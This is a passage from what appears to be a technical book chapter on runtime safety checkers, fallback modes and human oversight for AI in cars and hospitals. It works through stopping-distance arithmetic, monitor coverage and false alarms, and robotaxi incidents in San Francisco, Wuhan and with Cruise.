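
### A stopping check at 15 metres a second

Suppose the backup controller simply brakes in a straight line. The car travels at speed v, the brakes take t seconds to respond, and they then slow the car at a metres per second squared. The gap that the car needs to a stationary obstacle is:

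gap needed = vt + v²/(2a)

At 15 m/s with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car covers 4.5 metres before it slows. Braking at 6 m/s², which is plausible on a dry road, takes another 18.75 metres, so the car needs about 23.3 metres to stop. At 4 m/s², on a wetter road, it needs 32.6 metres.

| Speed | Gap needed at 6 m/s² | Gap needed at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 3.6 m | 4.6 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 11.3 m | 15.5 m |
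| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 23.3 m | 32.6 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 39.3 m | 56.0 m |

Now suppose the checker runs ten times a second and the AI has failed to detect a van parked 25 metres ahead on the dry road. If the AI proposes to hold the car's speed, the gap will be 23.5 metres at the next cycle. That is just enough room to stop, so the checker accepts the action. If the AI proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the gap will be about the same but the car will need 23.8 metres to stop, so the checker rejects the action. Holding a steady speed for a second cycle would reduce the gap to 22 metres, which is too short, so the backup takes over with 23.5 metres left and stops the car 25 centimetres from the van.

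That margin disappears if the measurement is slightly wrong. Suppose the sensor reports 25 metres but the true gap is 10% shorter, at 22.5 metres. The check passes, because 25 is more than 23.3, but even if the car braked at once, it would hit the van at about 3 m/s. To allow for a 10% error, the checker would have to require a measured gap of at least 25.8 metres.

A wrong assumption about the road does more damage. If the gap really is 25 metres but the brakes achieve only 4 m/s² instead of 6, the car hits the van at nearly 8 m/s. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a checker that predicts the next state from a nominal model, and any such prediction is only as accurate as the model. A designer can assume the worst road, but the car must then keep an extra nine metres clear even on dry days.

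### Handing control back

The condition for returning control to the AI has to be stricter than the condition for taking it away. If the checker returned control as soon as the gap was large enough, the AI might repeat its mistake immediately, and the car would alternate between braking and accelerating.

Mehmood and colleagues derive both switching conditions from the worst action the AI could take. Suppose the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 15 m/s, one cycle of full acceleration uses up about 2.4 metres of margin, because the car moves forward and then needs more room to stop. The backup takes over when the margin falls below 2.4 metres, whatever the AI has proposed. Control returns to the AI only when the margin exceeds m times that amount, where m is a number of cycles that the designer chooses. With m = 10, the car would need about 24 metres of margin, or a gap of 47 metres at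 15 m/s.

This test is more cautious because it does not depend on the AI's proposal. At a gap of 25 metres, it would already have switched to the backup, while the check on the proposed action let the AI continue for one more cycle. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses the check on the proposed action and adds a waiting time before control returns to the AI, long enough for the vehicle to settle under the backup. Neither a larger margin nor a waiting time repairs the AI, so a network that failed to detect the van will probably still fail to detect it.

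### How much risk remains

The risk that remains with a checker is the rate at which the AI produces dangerous outputs multiplied by the share of them that the checker fails to stop. Engineers call the share it does stop its coverage:

remaining rate = dangerous-output rate × (1 − coverage)

If an AI produces one dangerous output in 1,000 hours and the checker stops 99% of them, one gets through in 100,000 hours.

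Developers have to measure coverage on the cases where the AI is wrong. At ten decisions a second, an AI makes 36 million decisions in 1,000 hours, and in this example only one of them is dangerous. A useless checker that approved everything would be right about all the others. As with a second channel, the checker must catch about 300 failures in a row to show 99% coverage, which at this rate would take 300,000 hours of driving. Developers therefore create failures in simulation, and then have to argue that these resemble real ones.

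Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a checker's coverage can't be measured once and reused whenever the AI improves, because coverage depends on which mistakes the AI makes. They trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved it at several stages. Each version drove the same routes without a checker until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each crash with a lidar-based checker that could brake during the last two seconds, and counted how many crashes it prevented. Further training sometimes made the checker less effective, and could even make the car as a whole less safe when the network on its own had become safer.

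In a hypothetical example, an AI causes 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres and the checker resolves 95 of them, leaving five crashes. After retraining, the AI causes only 20, but the checker resolves only 12, leaving eight crashes and reducing coverage from 95% to 60%. Removing situations the checker could handle would lower coverage but could not add crashes, so retraining must also have introduced at least three new situations that it cannot handle. The experiment used a primitive simulated car and a barely trained network, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. The result is still a good reason to measure coverage again after every update.

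### The price of false alarms

A checker also stops some safe actions. If it does so once in a million decisions and the car makes ten decisions a second, the car makes a needless intervention about every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make about 360 a day. To reduce the rate to one needless intervention per 10,000 hours of driving, the checker would have to be wrong only once in 360 million decisions.

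One way to reduce false alarms is to respond only when the alarm persists for several cycles. If the checker needs three alarms in a row, a single flawed measurement cannot trigger it, but this delays the response by 0.2 seconds, or three metres at 15 m/s. It also prevents fewer false alarms than multiplying the error rates would suggest, because the cause of one false alarm, such as a reflection from a wet sign, is probably still there a tenth of a second later.

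Needless interventions can be dangerous as well as annoying. Terrosi and colleagues mention that a car braking hard for no reason can be hit from behind, which they say happens often in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. Their experiment left out these rear-end collisions, so it made the checker look better than it would be in traffic.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that account for hazards caused by the checker's false alarms. Safety gain is the hazard that the checker removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the progress that the system loses. The first two add up to the hazard of the AI alone. If an AI alone causes 100 dangerous events, and the checker stops 80 but causes another five through false alarms, the safety gain is 75 and the residual hazard is 25. Judging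 by coverage alone, only 20 would remain. Weighting the events by severity also matters, since missing a pedestrian on the pavement is usually less serious than missing one in the road.

### When the checker needs perception

The stopping check is one line of arithmetic, but unlike a dose ceiling, it depends on knowing what is in the road and how far away it is. Another AI component usually has to provide that information. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* recommends safety monitors as a way to place less trust in learned components "where feasible", and the need for perception is probably the main reason such monitors often aren't feasible.

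Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, explain the difficulty in terms of the car's world model, its internal record of the road and everything on it. A checker simulates a proposed action against this model and rejects the action if the simulation shows an unsafe outcome. Engineers can build the checker by traditional methods and verify it thoroughly. But if a learned perception system has left a cyclist out of the model, the simulation will show no collision even if the action would hit the cyclist.

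The factory robot design in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has this weakness. During development, a language model turns a safety standard into a formula. The robot may continue only while its distance to a person is at least its top speed times the processing delay, plus 1.5 times its braking distance. For the car at 15 m/s, the formula requires 32.6 metres, exactly what the car needs if its brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of 6. The extra half of the braking distance therefore helps if braking is poor. However, the distance to a person comes from an AI detector that draws boxes around people in camera images. The margin cannot help if the detector misses someone, because there is then no distance to put into the formula.

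*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) considers an aircraft landing near ground vehicles, where the monitor receives only the vehicles' perceived positions. Even an ideal monitor can estimate the risk incorrectly when those positions are wrong, and better calculations cannot solve this. The paper calls a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal one would, so a cautious monitor can still underestimate the actual risk on the runway.

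Medical diagnosis has the same problem. A model's report that a scan contains no tumour looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A simple program can confirm that the scan shows the right part of the body and is sharp enough, but checking the finding requires looking for the tumour. Diagnosis also has no safe default like braking, so the usual backup is a radiologist.

Designers have four main ways to reduce a checker's dependence on AI perception.

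| Response | What the checker no longer needs | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric obstacle detection | To recognise what the object is | Low objects; hazards that are not objects, such as a red light |
| A different sensor | The AI's own view of the scene | Anything hidden from both sensors |
| Narrower operating conditions | To handle every kind of situation | A departure from those conditions that nobody notices |
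| Unfamiliar-input detection | To know the right answer | Mistakes on familiar inputs |

### Detecting an object without recognising it

A lidar measures the distance to thousands of points around the car. A conventional program can group the points that rise from the road into clusters and treat each cluster as an obstacle, without identifying what it is. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that such a program is certain to detect an obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings.

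This also gives a safe speed. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres, as invented values. The program is then certain to detect an obstacle 70 centimetres high from 25 metres away. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop within that distance at speeds up to 15.6 m/s. For an obstacle 50 centimetres high, the distance at which detection is certain falls to 15 metres and the safe speed to 11.7 m/s.

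An earlier design called Perception Simplex uses this lidar detector as its checker. If the AI misses an obstacle that the detector has found, the car brakes to a full stop. But the checker has no data on where the lanes are, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path.

Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the AI and the checker. First, when the AI proposes a dangerous action, the checker can send the obstacle's location to the AI's planner and request another plan before braking. The guarantee still holds because the car carries out the new plan only if it passes the same check. Second, the checker uses the AI's lane detection. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores those farther away.

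Designers of safety functions normally forbid a checker from using unverified AI outputs. Bansal and colleagues allow it if the output is independent of the function the checker protects, meaning neither feeds into the other. Lane detection qualifies in their design because it neither uses nor contributes to the list of obstacles. The checker cannot use output from an earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the checker.

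They tested the second link in CARLA, a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the AI's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system drove ten times in each situation.

| System | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
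| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No system collided with the obstacle when it was in the next lane, so the lane information mainly prevented needless stops. The driving network in these tests could not accept instructions from the checker, so the researchers tested the first link separately in another simulator, nuPlan. The car avoided an emergency stop and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough. Nobody has yet tested both links together.

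Ten runs without a collision are weak statistical evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. The case for safety depends on the proof, which holds only if the sensors work and the obstacles are stationary or moving away. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The tests also took place in clear daylight without traffic.

The assumption about lanes is the most debatable. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes, so using it in the checker adds no new kind of failure. But their formulas give a higher risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each connection, the probability of a dangerous result is 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with the AI alone. A checker that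 wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane will release the accelerator when it should brake.

How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. "Independent" here refers to how the functions are connected and doesn't mean that their failures are statistically independent. One network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, and glare or snow could easily hide a lane marking and a pedestrian at once. The design is probably a good trade-off on a motorway with clear markings, but developers should measure how often both functions fail together before relying on it elsewhere.

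### Separate sensors and narrower conditions

A checker with its own sensor does not rely on the AI's view of the scene. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, with a simple sensor such as radar and a conventional control law. They think strong assurance is feasible if the claim is narrow enough, for example "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". They call such a narrow domain a micro-ODD, where ODD stands for operational design domain.

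They also list three objections to such a checker: it may brake when the AI was already planning to steer around the obstacle, it may brake harder than necessary because it reacts late, and it does nothing about hazards outside its domain. They propose putting another AI-based layer between the main system and the emergency brake. If the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency brake would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. The middle layer, which builds a simpler model of the scene, could treat the box as a possible hazard earlier and change lanes.

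The middle layer does not need a safety proof, because safety still depends on the emergency brake. The middle layer only has to make emergency braking rarer. If it makes mistakes in the same situations as the main system, the result is more hard stops, which are much easier to accept than a collision. This works only for hazards that the emergency brake covers.

Narrower operating conditions make the checker's task easier. At 5 m/s, braking at 4 rather than 6 m/s² adds one metre to the stopping distance, compared with more than nine at 15 m/s, and a 10% error in the measured gap is only a few tens of centimetres near the stopping limit. A slow shuttle can therefore use worst-case assumptions that would make a faster car impractical. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several emergency systems for different conditions, such as motorways and city streets, and a selector to switch between them.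 The selector would probably need machine learning, but recognising a motorway is a much easier task than detecting every person on it.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another kind of checker ignores the AI's answer and tests whether the input resembles the training data. Delseny and colleagues describe two methods. One measures how far operational data have drifted from the training data and raises an alert when the drift exceeds a threshold. The other records the network's patterns of internal activity during training and raises an alert when a new pattern appears. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a third approach, which trains a separate model to predict how risky the AI's output is from the same inputs the AI receives.

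These detectors do not need the right answer, so they are attractive where no simple check exists. But unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones the AI gets wrong. A network may recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume that was absent from its training data, yet miss one in dark clothes even though the data included hundreds of similar pedestrians. A trained risk predictor could in principle learn that dark clothes lead to misses, but it has to work from the same dark image. It is also another learned component without a complete specification. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that engineers can sometimes treat conventional safety software as possibly perfect, but that failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to claim this about them.

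False alarms are a serious obstacle. A detector that flags only 1% of ordinary images may look good in a research comparison, but at ten images a second it would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. This is consistent with the 2026 tests of several monitors on a vision system for landing aircraft, in which the system was unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

Test scores also depend heavily on what the testers count as a failure, as Guerin and colleagues found when they evaluated monitors for image classification, drone landing and driving. Testers often treat every wrong classification as equally harmful, which is true of few real systems. Guerin and colleagues add that a result holds only for the model and conditions tested, so a detector that works well with one network may not work with its successor.

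Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives an upper limit on the probability that a monitor misses a failure. The limit is the sum of an error level δ, 1/(n + 1) for n calibration cases, and the distance between the real failures and the calibration cases. With δ at 5% and 99 calibration cases, the first two terms add up to 6%. The distance can range from 0 to 1, and a distance of 0.3 would raise the limit to 36%. Nobody can measure this distance for failures that have not happened yet.

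Such a detector is more useful when its alarm triggers a mild response. Passengers might hardly notice if the car slowed from 15 to 13 m/s for a few seconds every hour, but they would not accept an emergency stop that often. With the milder response, the detector could be allowed one false alarm in 36,000 decisions instead of one in many millions, and the lower speed would still cut the stopping distance on a dry road from 23.3 to 18 metres.

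## What the system does when its main channel is lost

When a checker keeps rejecting the AI's output, or the output stops arriving, the system has lost its main channel and a fallback must take over. A fallback that works for one machine can fail when many machines need it at once. This appears to have happened to robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan within four months of each other.

### Five steps and a time limit

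Designers can work through a fallback in the order in which it runs.

1. Detect that the main channel is lost.
2. Decide what to do about it.
3. Move to a reduced mode.
4. Reach a safe state.
5. Recover and return to normal operation.

The first four steps have to finish before anyone comes to harm:

detection time + decision time + action time < time the hazard needs to develop

Action time includes both changing modes and moving to a safe state. Each term should be a worst-case value, because a fallback that is fast enough on average is sometimes too slow.

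Suppose the hospital alarm from the earlier example signals its monitor every five minutes, and the monitor reports a failure after three missed signals. Staff may not learn of the failure for 15 minutes. If they then need five minutes to organise themselves and 15 to check every patient by hand, the last check may not finish until 35 minutes after the alarm fails, which is too long if a patient can deteriorate dangerously in 30. Sending the signal every minute would cut the total to 23 minutes.

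This calculation is easier in metres for a moving car. The car in the earlier stopping example needed 23.3 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If all its sensors fail at once, it has to stop within the stretch of road they had already shown to be clear. Taking 0.3 seconds to detect the failure and 0.1 seconds to decide what to do adds 6 metres, so the car needs 29.3 metres. A car whose sensors reach only 25 metres ahead would pass the stopping check, but if they all failed, it would need 4.3 metres more than it had confirmed to be clear.

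A machine can decide in a predictable time only if it doesn't depend on an answer from outside. A remote server or a person may reply late or never, so the designer has to set a time limit and choose what the machine does when it expires. Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe an online payments fraud model that must answer within 300 milliseconds. If the system waits 100 milliseconds before each new attempt, three attempts use up all the time and leave none for a fallback. The paper suggests running the fallback models alongside the main one so that their answers are ready, though this takes more computing. Retrying helps with a brief glitch, but it adds to the load on a server that is slow because it is overloaded.

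### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the reply before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed the replies.

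Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended rides. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars were stuck waiting for an answer.

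*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Responders use the hotline to get stuck cars moved, so the city's backup was overloaded on the same evening as the cars' own backup.

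Most of the reports reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending a service prevents new trips but does not remove vehicles already blocking a junction.

Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests, but CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes them to the cars losing contact with their base when the mobile network failed. The difference matters to a designer because extra assistants can't help a car that has no connection.

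Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issue that needed to be addressed in the regulator's rule-making. SFMTA asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for joint exercises to test them. The city has the stronger case, because Waymo's technical changes deal with dark traffic lights and the next emergency may be an earthquake. After Waymo cars stalled again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, the mayor asked California for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, a news report described proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from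 blocking emergency services (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

### How many people a fleet needs

A fleet's need for remote assistants is simple to estimate:

staff needed = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

In a hypothetical fleet of 2,000 vehicles, each vehicle makes one request an hour, and each request takes one minute. The formula gives 33.3 staff, so 33 would fall slightly behind. With 34 staff, the average wait would be about 78 seconds, according to the standard queueing formula for call centres, which assumes that requests arrive at random. With 40 staff, it would be about two seconds. If an emergency raises the rate to ten requests an hour per vehicle, the fleet needs about 333 staff.

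Suppose only 40 operators are on duty when the rate rises. They can answer 40 requests a minute, and each car drives for six minutes between requests, so only about 240 cars can keep moving. About 1,600 cars are stationary after 15 minutes. The queue stops growing at about 1,760 cars because waiting cars make no new requests, and each car then waits about 44 minutes for a reply.

No company is likely to pay 300 extra people to stand by for a blackout, so the design has to limit the number of requests. The company can train the cars to resolve the most common question themselves, or an assistant can answer it once for all the cars on a street. The company can also hold cars at the kerb before they enter the affected area. Requests from cars that block a junction should go to the front of the queue. Each car still needs a time limit after which it acts alone, for example by driving slowly to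 the nearest place where it can pull over.

Companies that run real fleets do not publish enough data to repeat this calculation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. Assuming each request took a minute, they could answer at most 1.4 requests per vehicle an hour. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies replied to a Senate inquiry, but none disclosed how often its assistants intervene. Faster answers also carry risk. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) notes that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

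All the cars in a fleet share the same remote assistance service, so it is a common cause of failure and not a separate backup for each car. One event can both create the need for help and make help unavailable. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is late on an ordinary day, but that on one day a year the cars make ten times as many requests and 90% of the replies are late. Over the year, 2.5% of replies are late, 25 times the ordinary rate, and almost all of them fall on that one day. A developer who measured the service only on ordinary days would miss this risk. The cars also share servers, maps and software updates, which can be common causes of failure too.

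Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, two academics who study autonomous vehicles, want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, Cyprus Mail reported. Cummings also calls for backup remote operations. These would help only if they did not depend on the same building, network and staff as the primary operations.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports around 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Videos showed cars standing on major roads and elevated highways. A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid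 to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some were inside for nearly two hours. AP reported that one passenger saw an on-screen message saying staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger got out alone. Police reported no injuries.

The police blamed a "system failure" after a preliminary investigation. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. They still had not done so in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

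凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to lost communication with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a fallback that stopped each car where it was. This explanation is unofficial, but if it is right, every car may have done what its designers intended. Stopping with hazard lights on is a defensible response for one car that loses its connection on a quiet street. But when one server problem stops 100 cars, some will be on elevated highways, and there will not be enough staff to reach them all.

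Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that the authorities suspended new robotaxi licences in April. They began issuing them again after an industry-wide review ended in late June. By August, passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in some of Wuhan's outer districts. Baidu has not published what it corrected. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The requirement is sensible because a car that needs a network to get out of traffic will be stuck there if the connection fails.

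### When pulling over did the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car braked hard and steered right but still hit her before stopping. Its collision-detection software then had to determine whether the car should stay there or pull over out of traffic. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over. Cruise reported that the car dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

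Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the engineering consultancy Exponent traced the decision to several errors. The system failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was.

Pulling over is reasonable after a scraped door, but the car relied on its perception to make that choice just after a collision had given reason to doubt it. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Testers would have to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Road testing alone was therefore unlikely to expose the flaw, and developers have to look for such cases in simulation.

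After regulators revoked its permit, Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software in all 950 driving systems. It wrote an update that would have kept the car where it was. The company eventually ceased operations. A more cautious rule would keep a car stationary after it touches anything it cannot identify, until a person has looked at the scene. Remote assistance suits this task fairly well, because such collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once.

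### Where to stop, and how to start again

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while many of the cars in Wuhan and San Francisco needed to move. No single default suits both cases, so the car's response has to depend on what has failed and where the car is. The car can keep an up-to-date list of stopping places it could reach with the equipment that still works. A parking space is better than a traffic lane, and almost anywhere is better than a junction or a fire station exit.

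The designer should also specify how long the car may stay there and who will move it. A car may formally have reached the minimal risk condition whether it blocks a lane for two minutes or two hours, but a lane on an elevated highway is not a safe place to stop. Emergency services have usually had to move the car. In Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, San Francisco's emergency-management director calls this role untenable. The article also describes a stationary Waymo car in Austin that forced an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting to reverse and take another route.

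Cars can also trap each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so somebody may have to free them in a particular order. Software that treats each car separately cannot plan that order.

Recovery needs a plan because if every car reconnects as soon as a server returns, the rush may bring the server down again. Waymo sent its parked cars back to their depots in waves and resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power. Before a restart, engineers should confirm that the fallback is ready, since using it may have drained a backup battery or left a car without a second channel.

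### Reduced modes for hospital and cloud AI

A hospital AI that runs on a remote server can lose its input data, the server or the connection. Stopping the AI is usually easy, but patients still need whatever it was doing for them. The hospital has three main ways to continue that work.

| Reduced mode | What it still needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler model without the failed inputs | A working computer and the remaining data | Lower accuracy |
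| Fixed clinical rule | A few measurements, and a local computer or paper | No allowance for patterns outside the rule |
| Manual work | Enough staff who can still do it | Less capacity; fading skill |

Suppose a model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and medication records. If the laboratory system fails, the main model could keep running without those results, but it might treat a missing result as a normal one. Polleti and colleagues prefer to switch to a model that never used the missing data, because developers can measure its accuracy in advance, while the main model's accuracy with gaps is harder to predict.

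Covering every combination of missing data would take 2^N − 2 fallback models for N groups of inputs, one for each case in which some but not all of the groups are missing. That is six models for three groups and 1,022 for ten, so developers have to keep only the few that cover likely failures well. (The paper gives the maximum as N!, which is also six for three groups but is wrong for larger numbers.)

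Polleti and colleagues tested their design on payments rather than patients. On a standard measure of how well a model finds rare cases, their worst ordinary fallback model scored about 9% below the main model. A last-resort model built into the main application scored 58% below the main model, although fewer than one request in ten million reached it. A 9% drop may be tolerable on a ward for a few hours, but a sepsis model that lost more than half its score might only distract the staff, and a fixed rule would probably be better.

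Each fallback model needs its own alarm threshold, because a score of 0.7 from one model may not mean the same risk as 0.7 from another. Staff also need to see which model is running, or they will trust a weaker fallback as much as the main model.

A fixed clinical rule needs no trained model. Britain's National Early Warning Score, for example, adds up points mainly for vital signs, and a nurse can work it out on paper. An insulin pump can return to a preset background rate. Clinicians should choose the rule and its limits before the failure, when they have time to compare it with the AI on past patients. The rule also has to run somewhere the failure cannot reach, so it should not be stored only on the same remote server as the AI.

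### Going back to manual work

Manual work has a capacity limit, just as remote assistance does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a radiology department reads 300 scans a day with AI and 200 without it. A three-day AI failure leaves 300 scans unread. If the department can fit in 20 extra scans a day once the AI is back, it needs 15 days to catch up. The fallback plan therefore has to specify which scans can wait.

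Staff may also be out of practice. If the AI fails at random about once every two years, a nurse who has worked on the ward for two years has a 37% chance of never having worked through a failure. If it fails only once every ten years, the chance is 82%. Making the main system more reliable therefore leaves staff less familiar with the manual backup, and a hospital that cuts staff to save money after installing the AI weakens the backup further.

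Lost skill is a latent fault, so the hospital has to test for it regularly, as it would test standby equipment. A ward can hide the AI's results from staff for an hour at a quiet time while the AI keeps recording them. Staff can then check the recorded results for anything they missed. The hospital should measure how many errors the staff make and how long the manual checks take, and use that time in the timing condition. Short, frequent drills are likely to reveal lost skill sooner than one long exercise every few years, but manual work will be harder on a busy night than in a drill at a quiet time. Drills also do not show whether staff would notice in time that the AI had failed.

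A hospital's plan may also rely on sending patients elsewhere when its staff cannot keep up. If neighbouring hospitals use the same cloud service, they will have returned to manual work in the same hour and may have no spare capacity.

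## Clinicians and drivers as the second channel

When an AI stops working, ward staff replace it by returning to manual work. More often, a person and an AI work on the same case at the same time, and the manufacturer or hospital counts this "human in the loop" as protection against the AI's mistakes. That protection depends largely on what the person sees before deciding.

### Four ways to combine a person and an AI

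- In independent reading, the person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and a rule or a meeting settles disagreements.
- In AI-first review, the AI answers and the person accepts or corrects the answer.
- In person-first review, the person decides and the AI comments on the decision.
- In supervision, the AI acts while the person watches and takes over if something goes wrong.

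Only independent reading produces two judgements that have not influenced each other, so the procedure itself does not raise the correlation ρ between their errors. A faint tumour, for example, is hard for both a radiologist and a network to see, so their errors can still coincide and ρ still has to be measured.

In AI-first review, the person checks the AI's answer, so the protection they add depends on how many of its errors they reject. Suppose an AI misreads five scans in 100, and a radiologist working alone would misread one of those five. If they read the scans independently, both are wrong on one scan in 100. If seeing the AI's answer first leads the radiologist to accept four of the five errors, four scans in 100 are still misread, only one fewer than with the AI alone.

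In person-first review, the AI does not influence the person's initial judgement, but it usually works from what the person wrote down. If a doctor never asked about chest pain, it will not be in the notes, and the AI is unlikely to flag a heart problem. The doctor also decides whether the AI's criticism is right. In supervision, there may be no second judgement until the person suspects a problem.

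| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Human workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reading | Fall if either reader can raise the alarm | Rise unless a further step filters them | A full reading of every case, plus disagreements |
| AI-first review | The AI's misses that the person accepts | Fall if the person rejects the AI's false alarms | Low only if checking is quicker than doing the task |
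| Person-first review | Fall if the person acts on good alerts | Rise if the person acts on bad ones | The full task, plus alerts |
| Supervision | The AI's misses that the person does not notice in time | Rise if the person takes over needlessly | Little activity but constant attention |

### Independent reading in breast screening

Breast screening used redundancy long before AI. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus conference may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. An AI can join the two radiologists as a third reader or replace one of them.

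*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists could not see the AI's results, and any scan above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected it. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that one radiologist plus the AI matched two radiologists and produced fewer false positives.

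*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI detected 25% of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after human readers have passed the scan. It missed the other three-quarters or so, as the readers had, though some of the tumours were probably too small for anyone to see at the time. In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader raised cancer detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new scans differed enough from the old ones to require a different alarm threshold.

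### Giving the second reader to the riskiest scans

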